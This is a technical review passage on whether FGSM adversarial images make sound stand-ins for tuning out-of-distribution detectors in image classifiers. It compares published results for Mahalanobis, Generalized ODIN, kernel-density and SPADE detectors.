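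A detector can detect most changes of style and still miss most new objects. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, tested this on DomainNet, which has images of the same 345 classes in several styles. They trained a ResNet on photographs of 173 classes and ran a version of ODIN on it. At the usual threshold, the detector caught 79.9% of rough drawings of the known classes but only 15.4% of photographs of the other 172 classes. This evidence is indirect, because a rough drawing is not an FGSM image.

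One defence of FGSM examples is that the human label doesn't matter, because a detector works on the network's features. If the perturbation makes the network classify a dog as a frog, the system's answer is wrong, and rejecting the image is right. This is reasonable, but it makes the dispute about features, which researchers have measured. The misclassified dog may have features much like those of an ordinary frog, while an unknown object need not resemble any class.

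### One direction out of many

The direction of an FGSM step depends on the loss gradient of one network, so a different network would produce a different perturbation. Natural anomalies come from new objects, new cameras or faulty sensors, and would be the same whatever classifier received them. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) describes OOD detection as independent of the model, whereas it describes adversarial images as exploiting the built-in assumptions of a family of models. The study left out adversarial images.

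The direction matters because raising the loss usually means moving an image towards another class, so many attacks produce images close to the boundary between two classes. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the consequence with a toy problem whose two classes are interlocking crescents of points on a plane. An ordinary network assigns every part of the plane to one of the two classes, even areas far from any data. Abbasi and colleagues added a third output for "neither" and trained it on points near the boundary. The network learned to reject points between the crescents but still assigned most of the empty plane to one class or the other. Spreading the "neither" points evenly around both crescents worked much better.

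A large FGSM step can overshoot the boundary, so the toy picture does not fit every FGSM image. But FGSM still moves images away from the normal data only in directions that raise the loss, while a natural anomaly can lie in any direction.

### Learning the marks of the surrogate

FGSM shifts every pixel up or down by the same amount, which leaves a faint texture that ordinary photographs lack. A detector can separate FGSM images from their originals by finding this texture, without learning anything about anomalies in general.

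Abbasi and colleagues found a clear case of this with real images. They gave a CIFAR-10 classifier an eleventh class for inputs it should reject, and trained versions of the network with different examples in that class. One version used images perturbed by an iterative form of FGSM, with a total attack size of 0.03 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The others used house numbers (SVHN) or CIFAR-100 photographs, excluding categories that overlapped with CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of test images each version rejected. LSUN is a collection of scenes.

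| Test images | Trained to reject iterative FGSM | Trained to reject SVHN | Trained to reject CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 0 | 36.8 |
| DeepFool | 14.1 | 0.05 | 33.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 95.3 |
| SVHN | 0.04 | 99.9 | 93.4 |
| LSUN | 15.9 | 0 | 85.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.1 | 0.6 | 65.0 |

The network trained on perturbed images rejected every FGSM image but almost no house numbers. The network trained on house numbers did no better on other anomalies, even though house numbers are real images. The problem is therefore that a stand-in can be too narrow, whether it is artificial or natural. Abbasi and colleagues suggest checking how an ordinary classifier labels the candidate images. Most house numbers fell into about five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, while CIFAR-100 images spread more evenly and made better training examples.

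The surrogate did much better on handwritten digits. A digit classifier trained to reject iterative FGSM images also rejected 80.8% of typeface letters and all characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. The surrogate's failure on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't extend to every dataset, though photographs are closer to most practical uses.

*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) found the same kind of overfitting without adversarial examples. A classifier trained on only some of the anomalies had an AUROC of 75%, compared with 98% for one trained on a broad set of unrelated images instead of any true anomalies. In one training set, the anomalies were blue, and the classifier learned to flag blue and missed anomalies in other colours.

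*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports that training on labelled anomalies that resemble normal data improved detection of similar anomalies but could greatly worsen detection of different ones. Labelled anomalies that were unlike the normal data were more useful. FGSM images are close to normal data, which supporters count as an advantage, so tuning on them may tighten the detector's boundary only on the side where those images lie.

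All three studies trained whole networks on the anomalies. Tuning the Mahalanobis detector adjusts only a preprocessing size and a few layer weights, so the detector is far less able to learn a texture. Mondal and colleagues nevertheless suggest that post-hoc detectors with several settings may overfit to adversarial perturbations in the same way. The main danger for the Mahalanobis detector is relying on the wrong layers.

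### A two-layer illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how large the damage can be. Suppose a detector has two layers that each give every image an anomaly score, with higher scores meaning more abnormal. On normal images, the two scores are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. FGSM mainly affects the first layer, shifting the means to 3 and 0.5. Natural anomalies mainly affect the second, shifting the means to 0.5 and 3. The variances stay the same.

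The detector adds the scores with weights $\alpha = (\alpha_1, \alpha_2)$. If a kind of anomaly shifts the means by $\delta = (\delta_1, \delta_2)$, its combined score lies on average

$$d = \frac{\alpha_1\delta_1 + \alpha_2\delta_2}{\sqrt{\alpha_1^2+\alpha_2^2}}$$

standard deviations above that of normal images. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, we get

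$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{TNR at 95\% TPR} = \Phi(d - 1.645).$$

With enough data, a logistic regression fitted to normal and FGSM images finds weights proportional to the FGSM shift, (3, 0.5). For FGSM images this gives $d = \sqrt{9.25} \approx 3.04$ and an AUROC of 98%. For natural anomalies it gives

$$d = \frac{3 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 3}{\sqrt{9.25}} \approx 0.99,$$

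and the AUROC is only 76%.

| Layer weights | FGSM images caught | Natural anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to FGSM, (3, 0.5) | 92% | 26% |
| Equal, (1, 1) | 80% | 80% |
| Fitted to natural anomalies, (0.5, 3) | 26% | 92% |

The detector looks excellent on the tuning set but misses about three quarters of the natural anomalies. With equal weights, it would have caught about three times as many as it does.

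The loss depends on the angle $\theta$ between the two shifts, which is about 71 degrees here. With weights fitted to FGSM, $d$ for natural anomalies is the length of their shift times $\cos\theta$. FGSM would be a perfect substitute if the angle were zero. At 90 degrees the detector would do no better than chance, and beyond that it would rank natural anomalies as more normal than normal images. Equal weights are about 36 degrees off the ideal direction for these natural anomalies, so FGSM tuning would beat them only if $\theta$ were below about 36 degrees.

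### Fitting to one set of outliers and meeting another

The same problem arises with any tuning set. Shafaei and colleagues point out that the outliers used to fit a detector may differ from those it meets later, and that testing it on more outliers of the same kind hides this. They therefore proposed OD-test, which uses three datasets:

1. Train the underlying model on a source dataset, which defines what is normal.
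2. Fit the detector's remaining settings, including its threshold, to separate held-out source images from a second dataset.
3. Measure how well the detector separates new source images from a third dataset, which played no part in the fitting.

For the softmax baseline, step 1 is training the classifier and step 2 is choosing the threshold. For each method, Shafaei and colleagues repeated the procedure over all 308 compatible combinations of seven image datasets and two kinds of noise, and averaged the accuracy. They weighted normal images and outliers equally, so guessing would score 50%. For comparison, they ran the conventional test on 46 pairs of datasets.

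An ordinary neural network trained to distinguish the source images from those in the second dataset failed most clearly. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on the third. In general, the two-dataset test inflated scores most for methods with more freedom to fit the outliers. ODIN, which has only a few settings, did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

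OD-test makes the general objection to surrogates, but it also supports part of Lee and colleagues' case, because tuning on FGSM images and testing on natural anomalies already keeps the three datasets separate. That separation makes the test fair, but the detector may still be badly tuned. Shafaei and colleagues recommend fitting to the widest available variety of outliers, and FGSM images made with one attack and one network have very little variety. Their study did not test FGSM tuning or the Mahalanobis detector, so its figures don't measure how much performance either would lose.

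Tuning on the test anomalies themselves is even worse. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) illustrates the problem in visual question answering, where a system answers written questions about images. The paper examines a benchmark where answers that are common in training are rare in the test, and vice versa. Most published methods had been tuned on the test set, which let them exploit this reversal. Some simple methods, including one that answered at random, beat the best published results on certain types of question. Anyone who rejects FGSM examples therefore needs to tune on something other than the test anomalies.

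### Tuning on normal data alone

Hsu and colleagues responded by doing without anomalies, real or artificial. Their detector, Generalized ODIN, replaces ODIN's fixed temperature with a scaling factor that the network learns for each input. They also choose the size of the preprocessing perturbation using normal images instead of OOD images.

The learned scaling factor comes from an explanation of overconfidence. A classifier's probabilities assume that the input belongs to the training distribution, an event that Hsu and colleagues write as $d_{\text{in}}$. By the definition of conditional probability,

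$$p(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}.$$

Suppose an input has a 10% chance of being in-distribution and a 9% chance of being both in-distribution and a dog. The classifier then gives dog a probability of 0.09/0.1, or 90%. Dividing by the small chance of being in-distribution hides that the input is probably an anomaly.

Hsu and colleagues build this division into the network by computing each logit as

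$$f_i(x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)}.$$

Here $g(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its last features. In the most robust version that Hsu and colleagues tested, $h_i(x)$ is the cosine similarity between those features and a learned vector for class $i$. They train the network on ordinary labelled images, then use the largest $h_i(x)$, before it is divided by $g(x)$, as the score for normality. They hope that $h_i$ and $g$ will learn to behave like the numerator and denominator above, but acknowledge that the training doesn't guarantee this, so the case for the method depends on its results.

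For the preprocessing step, Hsu and colleagues pick the size that gives normal validation images the highest total score:

$$\epsilon_{\text{pre}}^* = \arg\max_{\epsilon} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{val}}} S(\hat{x}_\epsilon),$$

where $\hat{x}_\epsilon$ is the image after a step of size $\epsilon$. They try six sizes from 0.0025 to 0.08, each double the last, and suggest halving the winner to guard against overshooting. The search needs neither anomalies nor class labels.

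A bigger step raises the score as long as the network behaves linearly around the image, so this rule selects roughly the largest step for which the linear approximation holds. The rule relies on Liang and colleagues' observation that preprocessing raises the scores of normal images more than those of anomalies. If some anomalies gained just as much, the rule would still give the same step. In Hsu and colleagues' tests, it maintained or improved performance for all four kinds of score.

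But the rule doesn't work for choosing the Mahalanobis detector's layer weights, because each layer's score is zero or less, and setting every weight to zero would raise the total. Hsu and colleagues therefore weighted all the layers equally. The table compares equal weighting with Generalized ODIN and with Lee and colleagues' published figures for weights tuned on the test anomalies. The figures are TNR at 95% TPR, in percent, for DenseNet classifiers.

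| Training data | Anomalies | Mahalanobis, tuned on the test anomalies | Mahalanobis, equal weights | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 95.0 | 90.9 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 97.2 | 91.7 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.8 | 90.6 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.6 | 82.0 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 91.4 | 82.6 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 82.5 | 43.3 | 77.0 |

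Equal weights lose few detections in most rows but almost half in the last one. They are a reasonable baseline for FGSM tuning because they require no surrogates. Generalized ODIN, which used no anomalies for training or tuning, beat the tuned Mahalanobis detector in five of the six rows, though Hsu and colleagues note that the tuned detector did slightly better with a ResNet. The comparison is also inexact because each team trained its own networks.

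Generalized ODIN has drawbacks too. It can't be added to an already trained classifier, and it lowered the DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.0% to 75.9%. It also detected purely semantic shift less well than the softmax baseline, with an AUROC of 69.8% compared with 75.1% on DomainNet photographs of unknown classes.

Macêdo and colleagues object that Hsu and colleagues used the CIFAR validation images twice, first to choose the preprocessing size and then as the normal images in the detection test. They argue this may have inflated the results. They say Hsu and colleagues should have taken the validation images from the training set, which would probably have reduced both classification accuracy and detection performance.

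Hsu and colleagues' description of their procedure confirms the overlap. They chose the preprocessing size that gave those normal images the highest scores, and high scores on normal images help a detector in the test. But they chose among only six sizes, without looking at any anomalies, so the gain from the overlap was probably small. It is unlikely to explain leads of several points over the equal-weight Mahalanobis detector, whose preprocessing size they chose in the same way. The loss from training on fewer images is harder to estimate. Hsu and colleagues found that the amount of training data had a large effect on detection.

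### Whether a surrogate has to resemble an anomaly

Supporters of surrogates can reasonably reply that a tuning set is for choosing between settings, so a surrogate only has to rank them correctly. It can look nothing like a real anomaly, and give a badly wrong estimate of the detector's performance, as long as the settings that work best on it also work best on real anomalies.

Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* with two kinds of synthetic anomaly: normal images with a patch copied to another place, and blends of two normal images made with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They used these anomalies to choose among ten pretrained networks as the basis for a nearest-neighbour detector, on tasks involving birds, flowers and industrial products. In seven of eight cases, they chose the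 network that was actually best.

Fung and colleagues found that images from Tiny ImageNet, which many researchers use as training anomalies, were useless for choosing between detectors because they were too easy to detect. If every detector gets nearly all the images right, the scores are too close to show which detector is better.

Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about industrial defects in *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection Under Data Scarcity*. They used an image-editing model to add defects of four severities to pictures of flawless products, then chose a detector for each product by its AUROC on the edited pictures. They measured regret, the gap between the chosen detector's AUROC on real defects and the best candidate's. Using the single detector that was best across all products gave an average regret of 0.029, even though finding that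 detector required the real test data. Choosing with only the faintest synthetic defects reduced the regret to 0.016, while using any one of the more severe levels gave 0.024 or 0.025.

More realistic synthetic defects were also better for choosing detectors. In a smaller comparison, the single best detector had a regret of 0.038. Choosing detectors with defects from two modern image-editing methods reduced it to about 0.01, while cruder, hand-designed defects reduced it only to 0.027. The rankings didn't carry over to outlining the defects, where the chosen detectors did worse than the single best one, probably because the synthetic defects were larger than real ones. Pröll and colleagues also describe Fung and colleagues' method as having low selection accuracy on industrial data, which makes the seven-out-of-eight result look less general.

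These studies support using surrogates, but neither tested FGSM. Engineers can make an FGSM perturbation as faint as they like, so FGSM images can meet the difficulty requirement. It is much less clear that FGSM images rank settings correctly. In the two-layer example, they ranked the three sets of weights in exactly the reverse of the right order, and weakening the perturbation without changing its direction would not help.

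The way the attack size is chosen can also make the surrogates less useful for ranking detectors. Mondal et al. try sizes of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1, tune the detector on each, and keep the size at which the tuned detector does best on freshly made surrogates. This avoids using real anomalies, but it favours the FGSM images that are easiest to detect. Fung et al. and Pröll et al. found that easy surrogates were the least useful for choosing a detector.

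## Whether adversarial and natural anomalies look alike inside a network

Settings chosen on FGSM images suit natural anomalies only if both kinds of input affect the detector's scores in much the same way. In the two-layer example, which used invented numbers, the two kinds affected different layers, and the tuned detector missed most of the natural anomalies. Results on real data are mixed, partly because researchers have compared different things.

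### Both kinds differ from the training data

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a set of adversarial inputs could have come from the same distribution as the training data. They worked on the raw inputs and did not use the network's features. Their main measure was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which looks for the function whose average differs most between two sets of inputs:

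$$\text{MMD}(A, B) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \Big( \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} f(a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} f(b) \Big).$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two sets, and $\mathcal{F}$ is a family of smooth functions. If the sets have the same source, no function in the family should have very different averages on them. Grosse and colleagues used resampling to estimate how large the MMD would be by chance, and rejected a common source if the p-value was below 0.05. They ran the test 200 times for each set size and counted a size as sufficient if they rejected a common source every time.

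Fifty FGSM examples were enough for the test to tell them from normal data on each of three datasets: MNIST digits, Android apps (DREBIN) and blood measurements from people with and without breast cancer (MicroRNA). Normal data passed the test about 95% of the time. The result for the apps means little, because their features are all 0 or 1 and FGSM turns them into fractions. The test became less reliable when the sets were smaller or included more normal inputs, and it cannot be used on a single input.

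Grosse and colleagues also argue that adversarial inputs must differ from the training data, since the classifier would otherwise get them right. This argument applies to anything a classifier gets wrong, including ordinary test images, so it is weak evidence about attacks in particular. The measurements are better evidence, and they support one premise of the FGSM recipe, that perturbed images are statistically unlike normal ones.

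The study included no natural OOD dataset, so its results do not show that perturbed images resemble natural anomalies. Its closest comparison was with MNIST images altered in ordinary ways. The energy distance in the table is a second measure of how far apart two sets are.

| Images compared with the training data | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test images | 0.105 | 130.9 |
| FGSM, attack size 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.9 |
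| FGSM, attack size 0.275 | 0.603 | 214.0 |
| Mirrored | 0.306 | 135.0 |
| Blurred | 1.021 | 128.5 |
| Subsampled | 2.159 | 102.7 |

FGSM raised both the MMD and the energy distance, while blurring and subsampling raised the MMD but lowered the energy distance. (According to the paper's text, blurring raised only the energy distance, which contradicts these figures.) Two sets of images can therefore both be far from the training data, but in different ways.

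### The same channels respond to both

The best evidence for likeness comes from Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*. Their detector looks at each channel of a network separately. It averages the channel over the image to get a single number, $f_{\ell c}(x)$ for channel $c$ of layer $\ell$, and checks how common that number is among training images:

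$$\hat p_{\ell c}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(f_{\ell c}(x) - f_{\ell c}(x_i)\big)^2}{\sigma_{\ell c}^2}\right).$$

The sum runs over 5,000 random training images, and $\sigma_{\ell c}$ controls how close a training image must be to contribute. A logistic regression fitted to training images and their FGSM versions then gives each channel a weight. The Mahalanobis detector uses only one weight per layer, so this detector depends even more on FGSM images exposing the right features.

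To find out why the weights worked on real anomalies, Erdil and colleagues used each channel as a detector by itself and plotted its AUROC for FGSM images and four natural datasets, which were SVHN (house numbers), Tiny ImageNet, and the scene datasets LSUN and iSUN. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the five curves had similar shapes, lower in the early channels and higher in the later ones. The curves for CIFAR-100 were also similar, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this held for all four natural datasets or only most of them.

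This is close to the comparison needed to resolve the dispute. In the two-layer example, a plot of this kind would show FGSM images at 98% in the first layer and 64% in the second, and natural anomalies at 64% in the first and 98% in the second. Erdil and colleagues found no similar reversal between layers.

The similarity was judged from the plots, and no correlation was given. If later channels respond more strongly to any unusual input, the curves for any two kinds of anomaly will rise together, even if each kind affects different later channels most. The density also doesn't show whether an anomaly raises or lowers a channel's value. Suppose a channel averages 0 on normal images, FGSM pushes it to 3 and house numbers push it to −3, and both values are equally rare. The channel then detects both anomalies equally well, although they have opposite effects on the network. This doesn't matter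 for a detector that uses only the densities, but it means equal AUROCs are not evidence of similar features.

How closely adversarial images resemble natural anomalies also depends on the attack size. Erdil and colleagues tried sizes of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 2 and 5, and chose among them by performance on held-out FGSM images. They do not state the pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, a size of 1 would push every value to one end of the range, so they probably standardized the pixels first. A size of 1 would then be roughly 50 brightness levels in an 8-bit image, and 0.01 would be about half a level.

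The table gives the percentage of natural anomalies missed at the usual threshold, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The energy detector uses a network trained further on FGSM images and scores each image by the logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated logits.

| Detector | Anomalies | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel densities | SVHN | 17.5 | 12.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
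| Channel densities | Tiny ImageNet | 32.5 | 17.3 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 19.0 |
| Mahalanobis | SVHN | 44.3 | 26.5 | 8.4 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Mahalanobis | Tiny ImageNet | 12.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 | 16.1 | 11.6 |
| Energy | SVHN | 0.03 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 77.6 | 57.8 |
| Energy | Tiny ImageNet | 76.1 | 61.7 | 35.9 | 30.4 | 37.4 |

The energy detector's results varied the most with attack size. After training on the faintest FGSM images, it caught nearly every house number but missed three quarters of the Tiny ImageNet pictures and almost all images of Gaussian noise. After training on images with an attack size of 2, it caught all the noise but missed most of the house numbers. The attack size used in training can therefore change which natural anomalies a detector catches. Results for the channel densities varied less, and an attack size of 1 worked well for them on all four natural datasets.

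Erdil and colleagues compared the channels only for photographs. They also tried the detector on networks that outline structures in brain scans, with scans from other sites or of another type as the anomalies. It beat the five alternatives they tested, but missed 40% to 44% of the anomalies for one network and 12% to 45% for the other. FGSM examples may have been less useful there, or the anomalies may have been harder to detect, but the results don't show which.

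### Typical of one class and unusual for another

An adversarial image, unlike a picture of an unknown object, starts as a normal image of a known class. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) expected the network's features to reflect this difference. If a perturbation makes a classifier call a cat a dog, the image's features should be unusual for a dog but fairly typical for a cat.

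Their detector checks this with nearest neighbours. At each layer it finds the $k$ images closest to the input in a labelled set of normal images, and counts how many belong to each class. It then compares the counts with those expected for a given class $c$:

$$T_c = \sum_i k_i \ln \frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_{i \mid c}}.$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of neighbours from class $i$, and $\pi_{i \mid c}$ is the share of neighbours from class $i$ that normal images of class $c$ have. Suppose a normal dog has nine dogs and one cat among its ten nearest neighbours, and a normal cat has nine cats and one dog. If the classifier calls an image a dog but its neighbours are three dogs and seven cats, the image scores 10.3 when compared with dogs and 1.5 when compared with cats, so it looks much more like a cat.

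The detector makes this comparison for the predicted class and for every other class the image might really belong to. It turns each score into a p-value, the share of normal images of that class with a score at least as large, and combines the p-values across layers. Let $q_{\text{pred}}$ be the combined value for the predicted class and $q_{\text{other}}$ the highest one for any other class. Raghuram and colleagues use different scores for the two kinds of anomaly:

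$$S_{\text{adv}} = \ln \frac{q_{\text{other}}}{q_{\text{pred}}}, \qquad S_{\text{OOD}} = -\ln q_{\text{pred}}.$$

They drop $q_{\text{other}}$ for OOD inputs because nobody made those by perturbing an image of another known class. An object of an unknown class may be typical of no class at all. Some invented p-values show how much this matters:

| Input | $q_{\text{pred}}$ | $q_{\text{other}}$ | $S_{\text{adv}}$ | $S_{\text{OOD}}$ |
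|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image, correctly classified | 0.5 | 0.001 | −6.2 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial image | 0.001 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Object of an unknown class | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.7 | 6.9 |

A detector using $S_{\text{adv}}$ with a threshold of 3 would catch the attack and accept the unknown object. With $S_{\text{OOD}}$ it could catch both. If a detector could use both p-values and was tuned on FGSM images, it could learn to rely on a high $q_{\text{other}}$, which the unknown object lacks.

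The Mahalanobis detector cannot do exactly this, because it records only the distance to the nearest class at each layer. But if the hypothesis is right, there would still be layers where a perturbed cat image looks like a normal one, and its distance to the nearest class would be ordinary there. A logistic regression fitted to such images would give those layers little weight, even if unknown objects were far from every class in them.

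The hypothesis has indirect support. Raghuram and colleagues used it to design their detector, which beat five earlier ones in almost all of their tests on attacks. In their example of an SVHN classifier attacked with PGD, the distributions of the scores change from layer to layer. An attack keeps the pixels close to the original image but changes the network's answer, so the features probably fit the true class best in the early layers and the predicted class best near the output. An input can then be typical of its true class at some layers and unusual for it at others.

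Grosse and colleagues provide a partial check. They repeated their test one class at a time, comparing perturbed inputs separately with the class they came from and the class the model assigned. For FGSM, the test needed the same number of examples in both comparisons, 50 on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets. So FGSM examples can also be distinguished from their original class in the raw inputs. This doesn't refute Raghuram and colleagues, because a test on 50 images can detect a difference too slight to make any single image look unusual.

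### Which layers expose which inputs

Lee and colleagues plotted the AUROC of their distance score at each block of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, using images from Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and SVHN, and DeepFool adversarial examples. They cite Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and DeepFool, but not SVHN, as examples of anomalies that earlier features often separated better than the final ones.

DeepFool images, which are optimized against the network, share a pattern with two natural datasets, while another natural dataset has a different pattern. The anomalies therefore do not group by whether they are natural or adversarial. This supports using surrogates, because it suggests that an attack can expose the right layers for some natural anomalies. It also means that no single surrogate is likely to suit every natural anomaly.

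The comparison is rough, though. The axis starts at 30% in the plots for SVHN and DeepFool but at 60% in the other two, so some blocks probably separated SVHN or DeepFool images poorly from normal images, or even ranked them as more normal. The plots also omit FGSM, the attack that Lee and colleagues tuned on.

DeepFool images can be detected from the network's earlier features, which is also evidence against a strong form of Raghuram and colleagues' hypothesis, in which a perturbed image looks entirely typical of its true class in those features. Such an image would be at an ordinary distance from the nearest class, so a distance score could not detect it there. The network evidently amplifies even DeepFool's small changes enough for a distance score to detect them.

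Lee and colleagues' account seems to conflict with Erdil and colleagues' finding that later channels worked better for every dataset they plotted. The two groups used different scores. Lee and colleagues measured distance from the nearest class using all of a layer's channels, while Erdil and colleagues measured how common a single channel's value is across all classes. The networks don't explain the disagreement, since Erdil and colleagues used ResNets that Lee and colleagues had released, and Lee and colleagues report similar trends on ResNet and DenseNet. Whether an anomaly "shows up early" thus depends on the score as well as the anomaly, and evidence that adversarial and natural anomalies look alike under one score may not apply to another.

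Adversarial inputs also differ from one another. Lust and Condurache (2023), in *GIT*, fitted the Mahalanobis detector to FGSM images and tested it on other attacks. On ResNets, its AUROC for DeepFool was 45.1% with CIFAR-10, 41.9% with CIFAR-100 and 36.9% with SVHN, all worse than guessing. For the CW attack, it was between 82.6% and 88.3%. Lee and colleagues reported a much higher 78.1% for DeepFool on CIFAR-10. Lust and Condurache used a harder task, in which a perturbed image counts as normal if the classifier still gets it right. A detector that flags every perturbed image does badly under this rule, which may explain much of the gap.

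Grosse and colleagues found a similar split when they gave an MNIST classifier an extra class for adversarial inputs. They compared FGSM with JSMA, an attack that changes only about 20 pixels on average. After training on JSMA images, the classifier put 96.6% of FGSM images with an attack size of 0.275 in the extra class. After training on FGSM images, it put only 9.6% of JSMA images there. Grosse and colleagues suggest that JSMA images lie between the normal classes and that FGSM images lie off to one side of them. If so, FGSM is the less useful surrogate, at least on digits, because a classifier that learns to reject FGSM images doesn't learn to reject inputs that lie between the classes.

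### Certain about unrecognizable images

Most attacks make small changes to an input that alter the classifier's answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies large changes that don't alter it. The method repeatedly adjusts an image to lower the loss on its correct label, and pushes the image back out whenever it comes within a set distance of the original. The result can look like coloured noise, but the classifier still assigns it the original label with very high confidence.

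Borji measured the distance as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. At 16, the largest distance used for CIFAR-10, a value typically changes by about 74 brightness levels. Five people in a pilot recognized 88% of the images at a distance of 2.5 and 8% at 16. The ResNet's accuracy was 100% at every distance because Borji kept only images that it still classified correctly.

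The table shows the percentage of inputs each detector flagged at a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal images. The energy detector, which Borji used without further training, also flagged none of the large-perturbation images.

| Inputs | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 53 | 70 |
| PGD images | 0 | 98 |
| Large perturbations, same label | 0 | 100 |

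The 0% rate for perturbed images, compared with 5% for normal images, suggests that the perturbed images get higher confidence scores than normal ones. House numbers get lower scores. A confidence-based detector tuned on PGD images could therefore treat high confidence as a sign of an anomaly and miss the house numbers. Ma and colleagues' experiment with BIM-b showed the same kind of reversal. The Mahalanobis distance, in contrast, changes in the right direction for all three kinds of input. Perturbed surrogates can therefore be useful for tuning a feature distance in a way that they can't be for a confidence score, although the resulting layer weights may still be wrong.

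The problem could be milder for FGSM, which takes only one step and may leave the classifier less confident than PGD does. Borji did not test this. But Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network assigned very high confidence to its wrong predictions on FGSM images, so the same objection applies to some of these images.

The 100% detection rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because the Mahalanobis detector was probably responding to traces of the optimization, which no natural anomaly has. It was not responding to the loss of recognizable content, since it already flagged every image at a distance of 1, where people recognized 88% of them, about as many as without any perturbation.

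### Whether adversarial inputs lie in low-density regions

The usual theoretical case for FGSM surrogates is that perturbed images, like natural anomalies, lie where training data is scarce. Lee and colleagues' score is directly linked to this idea through their Gaussian model, in which an image's log density under a class is minus half its squared Mahalanobis distance from that class, plus a constant shared by all classes. As far as the model holds, ranking images by distance to the nearest class is therefore the same as ranking them by their highest class density.

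Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, avoid modelling the whole distribution. Their detector, SPADE, models only how far from its own class a normal example can plausibly be. For each class, it measures the distance from every training example to its $k$-th nearest neighbour of the same class, in the network's features. It keeps the distances above a threshold $t$ and fits them with a formula from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values such as record floods:

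$$P(Z - t > z \mid Z > t) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi z}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $Z$ is the distance, $\sigma$ sets the scale of the tail and $\xi$ its shape. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\xi = -0.1$, about 11% of the distances above the threshold exceed it by more than 0.1, and 0.6% exceed it by more than 0.2. SPADE does not classify an input whose distance from the predicted class is too extreme.

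Atienza and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial and OOD inputs differ. In their description, a human expert sees an adversarial example as typical of one class, while the model confidently picks another. The expert sees an OOD example as an odd member of a known class, and the model picks a class at random. (This description of OOD inputs fits covariate shift better than it fits objects from unknown classes.) Atienza and colleagues still apply the same test to both, arguing that it describes only normal data and needs no examples of anomalies.

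They also prove when an attack must end up in a sparse region. Suppose someone perturbs a training example so that the model assigns it to class $c'$ instead of $c$. In the network's features, let $d$ be a distance that nearly all pairs of examples from the two classes exceed, and let $r$ be the largest distance from $c'$ that SPADE accepts. To pass as a normal member of $c'$, the example has to move at least $d - r$. If the network stretches distances by at most a factor $K$, the size of the perturbation must satisfy, with high probability,

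$$\|x_{\text{adv}} - x\| \ge \frac{d - r}{K}.$$

With $d = 0.9$, $r = 0.3$ and $K = 10$, a perturbation must be at least 0.06 to move an example into the dense part of the wrong class. A smaller one that changes the answer leaves the example between the classes, where SPADE rejects it. The guarantee therefore covers only small attacks, and it covers almost none if $K$ is large. With $K = 1000$, the limit would be 0.0006.

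In tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, SPADE's AUROC was between 90.4% and 93.6% on five natural datasets and averaged 86.1% on adversarial images made with FGSM, PGD and a stronger combination of attacks. The adversarial AUROC rose only from 86.0% to 86.2% as the attack size increased from 0.001 to 0.004. If the perturbation itself were moving images out of dense regions, a fourfold increase should have made more difference. One possible reason is that such faint attacks succeed mainly on images that are already hard to classify, which may lie in sparse regions even before the attack.

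The studies in this dispute use "density", or something like it, for quite different quantities:

| Source | What it measured | Perturbed inputs | Natural anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Difference between sets of raw inputs | FGSM, JSMA and others | None |
| Erdil and colleagues | How common each channel's average is, one channel at a time | FGSM | SVHN, Tiny ImageNet, LSUN, iSUN |
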